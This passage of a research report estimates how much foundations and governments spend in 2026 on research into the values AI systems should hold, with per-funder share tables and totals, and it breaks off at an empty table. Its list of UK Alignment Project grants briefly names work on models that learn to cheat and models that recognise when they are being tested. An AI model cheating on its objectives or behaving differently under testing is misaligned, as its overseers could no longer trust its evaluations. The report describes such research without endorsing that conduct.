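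Several donors share the cost of this work, so the same spending could be counted more than once. Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund jointly invited applications for an earlier round of fellowships, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. The Navigation Fund has since handed its part to the Astera Institute, so the same fellowship could appear in the accounts of four organisations. Good Ventures also "appears now open" to supporting the field, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*.

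The newsletter also mentions Astera's plan to spend more than $600 million over ten years, or about $60 million a year, on neuroscience, including research into how the brain produces conscious experience. Neither definition includes this spending because the research is about brains.

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of AI-related conflict, keep AI away from malevolent or fanatical people, and improve the welfare of AI systems. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million. Macroscopic Ventures' own profile gives a figure of up to $100 million a year, but this covers investments as well as grants. Its past investments include early stakes in Anthropic. An AI company can spend the money it raises from selling shares on whatever it likes, so the $100 million should not be treated as a research budget.

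None of Macroscopic's stated aims is to decide which values AI should hold, but some of its grants probably touch on the question, since AI systems that negotiate with one another need some idea of a fair deal. If AI's values are one question among several in a tenth of its grantmaking, its broad share is 0.03, which adds $900,000 to the broad count. The one-tenth figure is a guess, which makes this large addition uncertain.

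### Small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, has closed. EA Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund is starting with about $1 million and will mostly support technical safety and governance. It will also consider work on digital sentience and on "flourishing futures", or how to make the world go well once catastrophe has been avoided, but it expects such projects to be "a small minority of grants".

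Work on flourishing futures could include values research, because a good future with powerful AI depends partly on how those systems behave. Even if a tenth of the fund's money went to the two subjects together, and all of that work included AI's values as one of several questions, the broad count would rise by only $30,000.

Regranting programmes give individual experts a budget to spend on grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports $5.1 million in 331 grants, including $200,000 for Forethought in February 2026. Manifund lists this grant under 2025 because its grantmaking year runs from spring to spring. Counting the same shares of this grant as of Tallinn's grant to Forethought adds $40,000 to the narrow count and $58,000 to the broad one.

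### Humanity AI

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur, made the largest civic pledge in October 2025, promising $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) quotes the network's president, Michele Jawando, as saying that decisions about who builds AI and "whose values shape it" would determine whether it serves human needs.

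The coalition's five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement, the humanities priority is about protecting artists from theft of their work, and the labour priority is about ensuring that AI helps workers instead of replacing them. A foundation can spend its entire share on such projects without funding any research into what an AI system should value.

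The money will also reach recipients by two routes. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund, while each foundation makes "aligned" grants from its own budget. The aligned grants are likely to be counted twice. For example, MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security. Adding MacArthur's grants to Humanity AI's $500 million would count that money twice.

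In May 2026 the pooled fund announced its first grants. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) names nine organisations that received $500,000 each:

- AI Now Institute, for research and policy work on labour, climate and government accountability
- Center for Democracy and Technology, for advocacy on civil rights and liberties
- Council on Foreign Relations, for policy analysis and public discussion
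- Distributed AI Research Institute, for research led by communities
- Partnership on AI, for cooperation between companies, academics and civil society
- TechEquity, for work on economic harms from the technology industry
- Kinfolk Tech, for art and technology projects about history
- Pulitzer Center, for journalism about AI
- Student Defense, for guidance to colleges on adopting AI

The fund also gave $3 million to AI Civics, a programme to give communities a voice in how AI is made and used, and planned a $10 million open call. Causeartist puts the first round at $8 million, but nine grants of $500,000 make only $4.5 million. The most likely explanation is that the $8 million also includes AI Civics. The named grants would then total $7.5 million, and the open call would bring that to $17.5 million, close to the headline figure of $18 million.

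AI Civics is the closest of these to values research, because it deals with who should have a say. But its first phase consists of meetings in public libraries, where people may be more concerned about facial recognition or their jobs than about a chatbot's principles. If AI's values are one question among several in half of the programme, its broad share is 0.15, or $450,000. The nine organisations may also touch on the subject occasionally. At a broad share of 0.03, their grants add $135,000. Neither AI Civics nor these grants add to the narrow count.

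Causeartist does not say how long the grants last. The estimate counts them as one year's spending, assuming the pooled fund will make a similar round of grants each year.

### The Lilly Endowment and Notre Dame

The largest gift to philosophers is probably from the Lilly Endowment, an American foundation built on the fortune of the family that founded the drug company Eli Lilly. It first gave the University of Notre Dame $539,000 for a year of planning on faith-based approaches to AI ethics, then another $50.8 million in December 2025. Daily Nous' *Notre Dame AI Ethics Project Wins $50.8 Million Grant* (2025) suggests that the second grant may be the largest single grant ever for a project led by a philosophy professor, in this case Meghan Sullivan.

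The project develops an ethical framework called DELTA, which stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. Parts of it have clear consequences for AI design. According to the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good's *DELTA*, AI may simulate companionship but cannot replace real relationships, and some decisions should belong only to human consciences. A chatbot designed on those principles might encourage a lonely user to phone her brother, and might refuse to make certain choices for her.

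Most of the money seems to be for helping people decide when and how to use AI. The institute is building networks of teachers, pastors and public figures, opening regional centres near San Francisco and in Washington, and running programmes for young adults. It also makes short-term grants of $100,000 for practical tools for religious, educational and technology leaders. Lilly's religious grants generally aim to enrich the lives of American Christians, so the endowment would probably have paid for much of this even if nobody had planned to influence an AI system's values.

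The estimate therefore gives the grant a narrow share of zero. It assumes that AI's values are one question among several in a fifth of the work, which makes the broad share 0.06. Over an assumed five years, the grant comes to $10.2 million a year, of which $610,000 goes into the broad count.

The grant is so large that a small change in its score has a large effect on the narrow total. If a coder judged a tenth of the work to be mainly about AI's values, that total would rise by half, or $1 million a year. The institute could resolve the uncertainty by publishing a budget that separates developing the framework from the hubs, programmes and regranting.

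### Other civic, scientific and religious funders

The Mellon Foundation, which supports the arts and humanities, has twice funded an Atlanta network for humanities research on AI. It gave $1.3 million in 2023 and $1.8 million in the latest grant, according to Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026). The network's earlier projects included a study of gaps in training for workers displaced by automation and a dataset of unlawful evictions. The new money will pay for a communications strategy, public events, a project manager and AI systems that help food charities share resources.

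This grant shows how broadly the phrase "ethical AI" is used. Whether an AI system should help run a food bank is an ethical question, but a different one from what the system should value. With a broad share of 0.06 and an assumed term of three years, the grant adds $36,000 a year. It may also be part of Mellon's contribution to Humanity AI, in which case the $500 million already includes it.

The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on science, religion and character, will award over $60 million through its Intelligence Venture, starting in 2026. Templeton Foundation's *Character Virtue Development* describes one of the six funding areas that share the money. In this area, the foundation invites studies of how AI may affect human virtues such as humility and practical wisdom, and of the moral consequences of delegating "judgment, care, or authority" to intelligent systems. A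 study of delegation could easily reach conclusions about how those systems should behave, but it would compete for funding with research on collective intelligence and human character. The estimate spreads the $60 million over three years and applies a broad share of 0.015, which adds $300,000 a year.

Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has funded one project much closer to the subject. Its AI2050 programme will give the philosopher David Danks $1 million over three years to study how people's values and AI systems change each other, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2026). For example, a company might train a chatbot to respect its users' wish for quick answers, and after five years the users might have lost patience with anything longer. The chatbot would then be following a preference it had helped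 to create.

Danks wants to understand such feedback loops and to give developers practical guidance. The first aim is mostly a study of human values, and the second includes deciding which values an AI should follow when people's own values are changing. The estimate counts half of the fellowship ($167,000 a year) under the narrow definition and 65% ($217,000) under the broad one. Danks is one of six senior fellows for 2026, and the estimate does not assume that the other five work on anything similar.

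The Cosmos Institute makes much smaller grants, usually of $1,000 to $10,000, to people who build prototypes within 90 days. According to its *Cosmos Grants*, it offers a $1 million pool with FIRE, a free speech group, for AI that helps people seek the truth. Part of the pool is computing credits rather than cash. One of the six projects that Cosmos highlights is Priori, a tool that shows the hidden choices in a chatbot's answer, including the values it assumes, and lets the user change them. The other five include learning tools and a security study. If the pool is spent in one year, a narrow share of 0.1 gives $100,000 and a broad share of 0.19 gives $190,000.

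A large AI budget can also contain no visible values research. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced more than $75 million in AI grants for 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). Its 149 grants included support for an advice service for small farmers and for better forecasting in medical relief. The estimate excludes these grants because applying AI to a good cause is different from studying the values AI should hold.

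### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, more than all the other donors combined. It has published no timetable for this commitment, but it has said it will spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

Most of the publicly traceable money is for other purposes. The foundation has announced two rounds of its People-First AI Fund, each worth $50 million, and neither funds research into the values AI should hold.

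Values research is more likely to appear among the foundation's grants for AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. There is no published list of these grants, so the amount the foundation spends on values research is unknown.

OpenAI's nonprofit has already paid for Democratic Inputs to AI and for Duke University's research on moral judgement, which is some reason to expect the foundation to spend more than zero on values research. The estimate for companies includes those grants, so this one excludes them. If 0.2% of $1 billion went to values research in 2026, the foundation would spend $2 million, as much as the middle estimate for all other donors. At 1%, it would spend $10 million.

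Grants from this foundation would also raise a question of independence, since much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. If a grantee concluded that ChatGPT should refuse a profitable kind of request, her finding would be unwelcome to the company behind her grant. The grants would still count as research spending, but a table of funders should show the foundation's connection to OpenAI.

### Why the big pledges mostly fall outside the narrow definition

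The largest sums above, excluding the OpenAI Foundation's, are Astera's $600 million, Humanity AI's $500 million, McGovern's $75 million, Templeton's $60 million and Lilly's $50.8 million. They total nearly $1.3 billion over periods of one to ten years. The estimate under the narrow definition includes none of this money.

The main reason is that these funders want to change what happens to people, by protecting workers, training journalists, helping farmers and supporting congregations. An AI system's values can affect all of these goals, but so can wages, copyright law and school budgets, so a foundation that cares about displaced workers has little reason to start by funding work on a chatbot's constitution.

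Much of the money also pays for advocacy, public meetings and professional networks, which are not research. These activities can help decide whose values AI follows, perhaps more than a journal article would. Jawando and her colleagues at Humanity AI could reasonably argue that citizens with more power will get better AI without any new theory of what its values should be, and that may be a good reason to fund civic groups.

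The broad total in the table below doesn't treat all of Humanity AI's work as partly about AI's values, because most of the coalition's priorities don't meet even the broad definition. Counting all of its $100 million a year at the usual weight of 0.3 would add $30 million, which is more than five times the broad total itself.

### The foundation table

Where a sum covers several years, the last two columns show one year's share. An asterisk marks an assumed budget or duration.

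| Funder and purpose | Year | Sum | Stage | Narrow share | Broad share | Narrow, per year | Broad, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI grants in general | 2026 | $100 million a year* | Assumed | 0.009 | 0.011 | $900,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | 2026 | $10–30 million | Planned | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Good Ventures, LSE research group | 2026 | $5.3 million over 4 years* | Commitment | 0 | 0.09 | $0 | $119,000 |
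| Longview, digital minds | 2026 | $5 million a year* | Assumed | 0.1 | 0.16 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34.33 million | Commitment, partly paid and partly conditional | 0.009 | 0.011 | $316,000 | $389,000 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2025 | About $30 million | Disbursement | 0 | 0.03 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 2026 | About $1 million | Seed money for grants | 0 | 0.03 | $0 | $30,000 |
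| Manifund regrant to Forethought | 2026 | $200,000 | Disbursement | 0.2 | 0.29 | $40,000 | $58,000 |
| Humanity AI, AI Civics | 2026 | $3 million | Commitment | 0 | 0.15 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Humanity AI, nine organisations | 2026 | $4.5 million | Commitment | 0 | 0.03 | $0 | $135,000 |
| Lilly Endowment, Notre Dame | 2025 | $50.8 million over 5 years* | Commitment | 0 | 0.06 | $0 | $610,000 |
| Mellon, Emory | 2026 | $1.8 million over 3 years* | Commitment | 0 | 0.06 | $0 | $36,000 |
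| Templeton, Intelligence Venture | From 2026 | Over $60 million over 3 years* | Commitment | 0 | 0.015 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Danks fellowship | 2026 | $1 million over 3 years | Commitment | 0.5 | 0.65 | $167,000 | $217,000 |
| Cosmos Institute, truth-seeking | 2026 | $1 million, partly in credits | Commitment | 0.1 | 0.19 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| McGovern Foundation | 2025 | Over $75 million | Commitment | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
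| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | 2025–26 | Two rounds of $50 million | Commitment | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Left out | Left out |
| Total | | | | | | $2.0 million | $5.3 million |

The low estimate under the narrow definition, $0.6 million, leaves out the two assumed budgets. The high estimate, $6.8 million, doubles those budgets and every narrow share in the table. It could still be too low if the table is missing a multi-million-dollar grant that Coefficient Giving or another large donor has made for values research.

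The broad total is less reliable than it looks because it depends on small shares of large budgets. Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic and Lilly account for nearly two-thirds of it. Counting a fifth of Macroscopic's budget as related to AI's values, instead of a tenth, would add $900,000 a year, more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's five grants contribute.

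## How much do governments spend on it?

Governments probably spend between US$0.5 million and US$8 million a year on values research under the narrow definition, with a middle estimate of about $2.5 million. The broad definition gives about $5.9 million. These figures cover the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia as of 2026. They are less reliable than the estimates for companies and foundations, because none of the public programmes described below has values research as its main purpose. The whole estimate under the narrow definition comes from a guess about how many individual grants and fellowships deal with the subject.

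### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the public programme most easily mistaken for values research. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, several philanthropies, and public bodies in Britain and Canada. In February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, bringing the total to £27 million. It also named a second group of backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department.

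OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the programme's £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the sum as $7.5 million, which the institute converts to £5.6 million. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the grant, and OpenAI says the money does not influence which projects win, according to Business Today. The announcements give no figure for any other backer, so the public share of the remaining £21.4 million is unknown. Business Today converts the £27 million total to $34 million, but it would be about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by the figures for OpenAI's contribution.

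Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60 projects from eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the 60 projects share the whole £27 million, the average grant is £450,000.

It isn't clear whether the UK government's £27 million for alignment research covers one round of grants or two. In February, the government said its Alignment Project fund would make £27 million available and promised a second round in the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). Later in 2026, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute may have spent the second round's money on the first, or one of the descriptions may be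 imprecise. Treating the £27 million as the first of several annual rounds would badly overstate the spending.

Most of the money will reach researchers well after the announcement. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. Some support may come as computing credits rather than cash. The estimate below assumes the typical project lasts two years.

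By its own definition of alignment, the programme falls mostly outside values research. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: stopping AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Applicants can take the aim as given, since almost anyone would oppose an AI system that sabotages a power station without needing a theory of what is good.

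Some government-backed safety research touches on questions about values. The AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* invites research on errors made by the people who judge AI systems' answers during training, including their "moral blind spots". Correcting a moral blind spot requires some view of what the person is failing to see. A project that set out to defend such a view would be values research, while one that only looked for ways to make tired or hurried judges more careful would be technical safety research. The institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* similarly invites economists to find incentives that steer AI agents towards "desirable equilibria". Somebody has to decide which outcomes are desirable, but the research it describes is on the incentives.

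### Eight of the 60 projects

Descriptions of eight funded projects show how the money is being used. The AI Security Institute describes three, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, the Canadian research institute Amii (2026) describes another two, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes the eighth.

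| Project or lead researcher | What it studies | Does it ask what values AI should hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, in language people can read | No |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale, MIT) | Rules and incentives for AI agents, and what agents should remember or forget | Hardly |
| Precision optimisation (Stanford) | Training methods with more predictable results | No |
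| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Stanford) | How training can produce a dangerous system | No |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | What data agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences | In part |
| Linglong Kong (Amii) | Correcting models that learn to cheat or drift from their purpose | No |
| Bei Jiang (Amii) | Measuring failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch | No |
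| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them | No |

None of the eight is mainly about the values AI should hold. *(Mis)aligned Preferences* comes closest. A person might reward a chatbot for praising her business plan even though, on reflection, she would rather hear that it will fail. Finding out what she would prefer on reflection is a measurement problem, but whether the chatbot should follow that preference, and what it should do if her employees want something else, are questions about values.

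If that project counts as partly about AI's values, the proportion is one in eight, close to the 0.1 already used in the estimate. The Yale and MIT project is a weaker candidate. Part of it studies how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs result. Counting both projects would raise the 0.1 to 0.25 and the programme's broad share from 0.03 to 0.075.

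Eight projects are too few to show that the other 52 contain no values research. If 17 of the 60 projects were values research, a random selection of eight would still have a more than one-in-twenty chance of including none of them. The eight are not a random sample either, because the institute and the researchers' employers chose which projects to publicise. The terms of the competition are stronger evidence that the narrow share is zero, because a proposal on whose values AI should follow would not have addressed either of the two challenges. The institute has published a list of all the awardees, so two coders could settle the matter by scoring each project separately.

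### Britain's programmes on responsible AI

Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) is a better place to look for work by philosophers. The Arts and Humanities Research Council is paying £15.9 million for it, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor leads it with Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data. Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)* dates it from November 2022 to November 2028, so the funding averages about £2.65 million a year.

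Museums and Heritage reports a further £7.6 million for a second phase lasting until 2027/28. This is almost certainly part of the £15.9 million, which covers all six years, so adding the two would overstate the programme's funding by nearly half.

"Responsible AI" usually refers to how people build, buy and use AI systems. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, which includes the main British research councils) says AI should be "responsible, ethical and accountable by default", and that regulations, standards and policies should encourage this. A BRAID researcher could therefore work on copyright or procurement for years and never study what values a chatbot should hold.

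The largest known projects have little to do with AI's values. UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* describes £3.5 million for three projects on live music, the arts and the environmental governance of AI. According to Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects*, the music project is about a fair future for the industry and the arts project about making immersive works with AI. Who gets paid when software can write a song is an ethical question, but it concerns musicians and companies rather than the values AI should hold.

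BRAID's fellowships are more promising. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* describes £2.4 million for researchers to work with companies, public bodies and charities, using expertise in subjects such as data ethics, copyright law and design. In 2025 the programme continued in two ways:

- It invited proposals for joint humanities research with Americans. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *AHRC BRAID DOT* lists public media and environmental sustainability among the subjects.
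- With the British Academy, it expanded a scheme of fellowships linked to government. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government* announces seven new fellows, whose purpose is to strengthen ethics and the public interest in AI governance.

A data ethicist who spends a year at a broadcaster may well have to decide how its chatbot should treat a contested election. The estimate assumes that a fifth of BRAID's work covers AI's values as one question among several. This gives a broad share of 0.06, or £159,000 a year.

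Responsible AI UK is larger. UKRI announced £31 million for it in 2023, to connect researchers who work on trustworthy AI and fund their projects. The estimate spreads that sum over five years, assumes that AI's values come up in a tenth of the work, and includes £186,000 a year in the broad count. In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) estimates that it has also secured at least £3 million in follow-on funding. That money comes from other grants and activities, so adding it could count the same awards twice.

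The AI Security Institute also has two smaller schemes, described in its *Grants*. The Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse. The other scheme covers 20 projects on society's resilience to AI, with subjects including how to protect people from software that works out their location from a photograph, and whether AI agents in a game might learn to collude without anyone intending it. Neither scheme spends anything on research into the values AI should hold.

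### A European project on moral machines

One British project with European roots nearly meets the narrow definition. The University of Kent's *Trust in Moral Machines* describes a study, running from 2024 to 2029, of when and why people trust AI to make moral decisions, such as who gets scarce medical treatment. Psychologists and philosophers are studying "artificial moral advisors", systems built to give moral recommendations, and how people judge those who rely on them.

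The project studies how people respond to machines' moral choices. If people trust a machine more when it refuses to sacrifice one patient for five, a company has a commercial reason to build one that refuses, whether or not refusing is right. A developer could therefore use the results either to choose better values or to sell more subscriptions. The estimate treats AI's values as one question among several in half of the work, which gives a broad share of 0.15.

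Kent calls it an "ERC/UKRI project". The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual researchers in any subject. Its ordinary five-year grants are capped at €1.5 million to €2.5 million, depending on the researcher's seniority. Assuming the project received €1.5 million, it would add €45,000 a year to the broad count.

The joint label could also lead to double counting. When Britain was outside Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, UKRI guaranteed funding for British researchers who had won European grants. The same project can therefore appear in both British and European records, although only UKRI or the EU pays for it.

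### The United States, Canada and Australia

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has an Ethical and Responsible Research programme, which is mainly about the conduct of scientists and engineers. One of its projects is at the University of Mississippi, where the Center for Practical Ethics' *National Science Foundation Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2) Program* describes work on ethics curricula. None of the programme's funding counts as research into the values AI should hold, and the same is true of the programme on safe machine learning that NSF co-funds.

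NSF terminated more than a thousand grants in 2025 after its priorities changed under the new administration. Many were in education and the social sciences, where one would expect to find research on AI and society. A terminated grant may have spent only part of its award, so a count of American spending should, where possible, use the payments listed on USAspending.gov, the federal government's spending website, for any grant that ended early.

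Canada's clearest contribution is part of the Alignment Project, so listing it separately would count it twice. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds four of the projects through its AI safety programme. Kong and Jiang each receive $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year with an option to extend for another. Neither is studying what values AI should hold, although Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, spoke of AI "aligned with our values" when he welcomed the awards.

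In Australia, for example, individual philosophers can get public money through the Australian Research Council's Future Fellowships, which are worth roughly AU$1 million each and support four-year projects. *Philosophers Among Recent ARC Future Fellowship Winners* (Weinberg, 2026) lists six philosophers in the latest round. Their subjects are logic for databases, the ethics of corporations, pandemics and biological weapons, quantum theory, policies to raise birth rates, and Spinoza's account of human agency.

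Of the six fellowships, Sandra Leonie Field's Spinoza project is the closest to values research. She will study when people's desires are really their own and when they come from outside. A developer who wants a chatbot to serve its users' real wishes needs to know this, especially if the chatbot has shaped those wishes. But the project's description doesn't mention AI, and general moral philosophy counts only if someone directs it at AI, so all six fellowships have a share of zero under both definitions.

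### Searching the award databases

The named programmes leave out most individual grants. Finding those means searching public databases, and the three largest differ in ways that affect the total:

- UKRI's Gateway to Research covers the British research councils. Each record gives a description, dates and the value of the award, and the results can go straight into a spreadsheet. It is a poor guide to the AI Security Institute's grants, because the institute is in a government department and takes applications through that department's own portal.
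- NSF Award Search covers American grants. NSF often splits a project among several universities and gives each its own award with the same title and abstract. These are separate payments, so anyone who deletes them as duplicates will lose money from the total. NSF also releases some grants in instalments, and the amount awarded so far can be well below the amount it intends to pay.
- CORDIS covers the European Union's research programmes. It lists a project's total cost and the EU's contribution to it. Only the second is EU spending.

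A reasonable first search would combine a term for the technology ("artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "language model") with one for the subject ("value alignment", "moral values", "machine ethics", "normative" or "pluralism"). The next steps are to remove grants that were not running in the chosen year, read the remaining descriptions, and apply the two rules.

The six Australian fellowships show why it is necessary to read project descriptions rather than rely on keyword searches. Searching the descriptions for "AI" together with any word that begins with "valu" finds one project, worth about AU$1 million. In that project, which is on databases, Guillermo Badia will develop "many-valued logics", in which a statement can be something other than simply true or false, and the description mentions AI as a possible application. The project isn't about the values AI should hold,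 so the correct total is zero. Searching for "ethic" finds three projects worth about AU$3 million in total, none of them about AI.

A national search would produce the same errors on a larger scale. CIFAR describes alignment as developing AI "consistent with human interests and values", and Yoshua Bengio, an adviser to the Alignment Project, refers to systems "aligned with human values" on the AI Security Institute's website. A keyword search that covered such descriptions could include the whole £27 million. Researchers use these terms loosely too. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 articles, found that computer scientists often use "value alignment" to mean aligning AI with humans in general.

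Keyword searches also miss relevant grants. A study of whose ratings should train a chatbot may never use the word "values", because computer scientists call the raters "annotators" and the problem "annotator disagreement". A project on whether citizens' assemblies should write an AI system's rules may be classified as democracy research. A second search can help, using terms found in the grants that qualified the first time.

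### The estimate for governments

The table shows the programmes whose budget is known or can reasonably be assumed. It converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, and euros at an assumed $1.15. An asterisk marks an assumed budget or duration. The Alignment Project row excludes OpenAI's money but includes contributions from other companies and philanthropies, so it overstates government spending.

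| Programme | Sum | Broad share | Narrow, per year | Broad, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, without OpenAI | £21.4 million over 2 years* | 0.03 | $0 | $430,000 |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million over 5 years* | 0.03 | $0 | $249,000 |
| BRAID | £15.9 million over 6 years | 0.06 | $0 | $213,000 |
| Trust in Moral Machines | €1.5 million* over 5 years | 0.15 | $0 | $52,000 |
| Six Australian philosophy fellowships | About AU$6 million over 4 years | 0 | $0 | $0 |
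| Total | | | $0 | $944,000 |

The narrow total is almost certainly above zero. Five large research systems fund thousands of projects on computing, law and philosophy, and some of these surely concern what AI should value. Judging by the Australian fellowships, each such project might cost about US$165,000 a year (AU$1 million over four years, at an assumed US$0.66 to the Australian dollar).

The number of such grants is a guess. The middle case assumes that each of the five places has three at any one time, plus ten that treat AI's values as one question among several. The high case assumes ten of the first kind and 40 of the second in each place. The low case assumes three and ten across all five places combined.

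| Annual government spending, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants mainly about AI's values | 3 | 15 | 50 |
| Grants with AI's values among several questions | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Narrow definition | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $8.3 million |
| Broad definition | $1.9 million | $5.9 million | $19.1 million |

A few weeks of work could remove most of the uncertainty about government spending, unlike the uncertainty about company staff, because the grant records are public. A single £5 million grant over five years to a centre for research on AI's values would add $1.3 million a year, more than half of the middle estimate.

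### What university salaries hide

Governments also pay for research through general grants to universities, which statisticians call general university funds. In Britain the main research grant depends largely on how expert panels have rated each university's past work. The university then decides how to spend it, and neither the government nor the university has to record how much went to a philosopher's book on machine ethics. Much of continental Europe also relies heavily on these funds, so a count based on project grants will miss a different proportion of the work in each country.

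A grant listed in a database may show only part of a project's cost. UKRI usually pays 80% of a project's full cost, as calculated by the university, and expects the university to cover the rest, so a UKRI award of £800,000 supports about £1 million of research. In the United States, NSF normally pays no more than two months of a professor's salary in any year. If she spends four months on the project, her university pays for the other two.

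One way to estimate spending on work done without a grant is to start from publications. If each of the 172 articles in the review of value alignment took three months of one person's time, at a full cost of $200,000 a year, writing them would have cost $8.6 million. This figure only illustrates the method, since many of the articles are technical and companies or grants will have paid for some of them. An actual estimate of hidden spending on values research would use a well-chosen set of articles and leave out the grant-funded ones.

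In the earlier invented example, 100 philosophers each spending one day a week on the subject cost $4 million a year, which is more than the middle estimate for government grants. Governments would pay only part of this, because students' fees and private endowments also fund academic salaries, so the estimate for governments leaves out the $4 million.

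## What do these sums add up to?

Companies, foundations and governments probably spend about $18 million on values research in 2026 under the narrow definition, with a range of $5 million to $55 million. The broad definition gives about $31 million, with a range of $10 million to $98 million. These totals, in US dollars, combine estimated payrolls with grants, some from 2025, that funders have mostly promised rather than paid. They leave out the OpenAI Foundation's grants on AI risk, the shares that companies give their staff, and research that university staff do as part of their ordinary jobs.

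### The total

The table shows the arithmetic in millions of dollars.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow definition** | | | |
| Company staff | 8 × 0.48 = 3.8 | 21 × 0.64 = 13.4 | 50 × 0.80 = 40.0 |
| Foundations | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 | 0.6 × 2 + 1.4 × 4 = 6.8 |
| Governments | 3 × 0.165 = 0.5 | 15 × 0.165 = 2.5 | 50 × 0.165 = 8.3 |
| Narrow total | 3.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 4.9 | 13.4 + 2.0 + 2.5 = 17.9 | 40.0 + 6.8 + 8.3 = 55.1 |
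| **Broad definition** | | | |
| Company staff | (8 + 0.3 × 8) × 0.48 = 5.0 | (21 + 0.3 × 30) × 0.64 = 19.2 | (50 + 0.3 × 100) × 0.80 = 64.0 |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | 7.5 × 0.03 ÷ 2 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Foundations | 5.3 − 1.9 = 3.4 | 3.4 + 1.9 = 5.3 | 3.4 × 2 + 1.9 × 4 = 14.4 |
| Governments | 0.9 + (3 + 0.3 × 10) × 0.165 = 1.9 | 0.9 + (15 + 0.3 × 50) × 0.165 = 5.9 | 0.9 + (50 + 0.3 × 200) × 0.165 = 19.1 |
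| Broad total | 5.0 + 0.1 + 3.4 + 1.9 = 10.4 | 19.2 + 0.1 + 5.3 + 5.9 = 30.5 | 64.0 + 0.1 + 14.4 + 19.1 = 97.6 |

Each company figure is the number of full-time equivalents multiplied by the full cost per employee. In the foundation rows, the $1.4 million (or $1.9 million) is the assumed contribution of Coefficient Giving and Longview. It is four times as large in the high case, which doubles both their budgets and the shares that go to research on values. Each government figure is the assumed number of grants multiplied by $165,000 a year, plus $0.9 million for the named programmes in the broad version.

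OpenAI's gift has its own row because the government estimate doesn't include it. No company grant appears under the narrow definition because the last known one, to Duke University, ended in 2025.

The low and high totals assume that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. This wide range is safer because the errors are probably related: someone who is too generous about what counts as values research at Anthropic is likely to be too generous about fellowships in Edinburgh as well. If the errors were independent, the usual method would be to square the distance of each low or high estimate from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a narrower range of $8 million to $46 million.

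### How much of the total is documented?

In the next table, a figure is "documented" if somebody published it, "inferred" if it follows from published evidence by a stated rule, and "guessed" if little or no evidence supports it.

| Input | Status |
|---|---|
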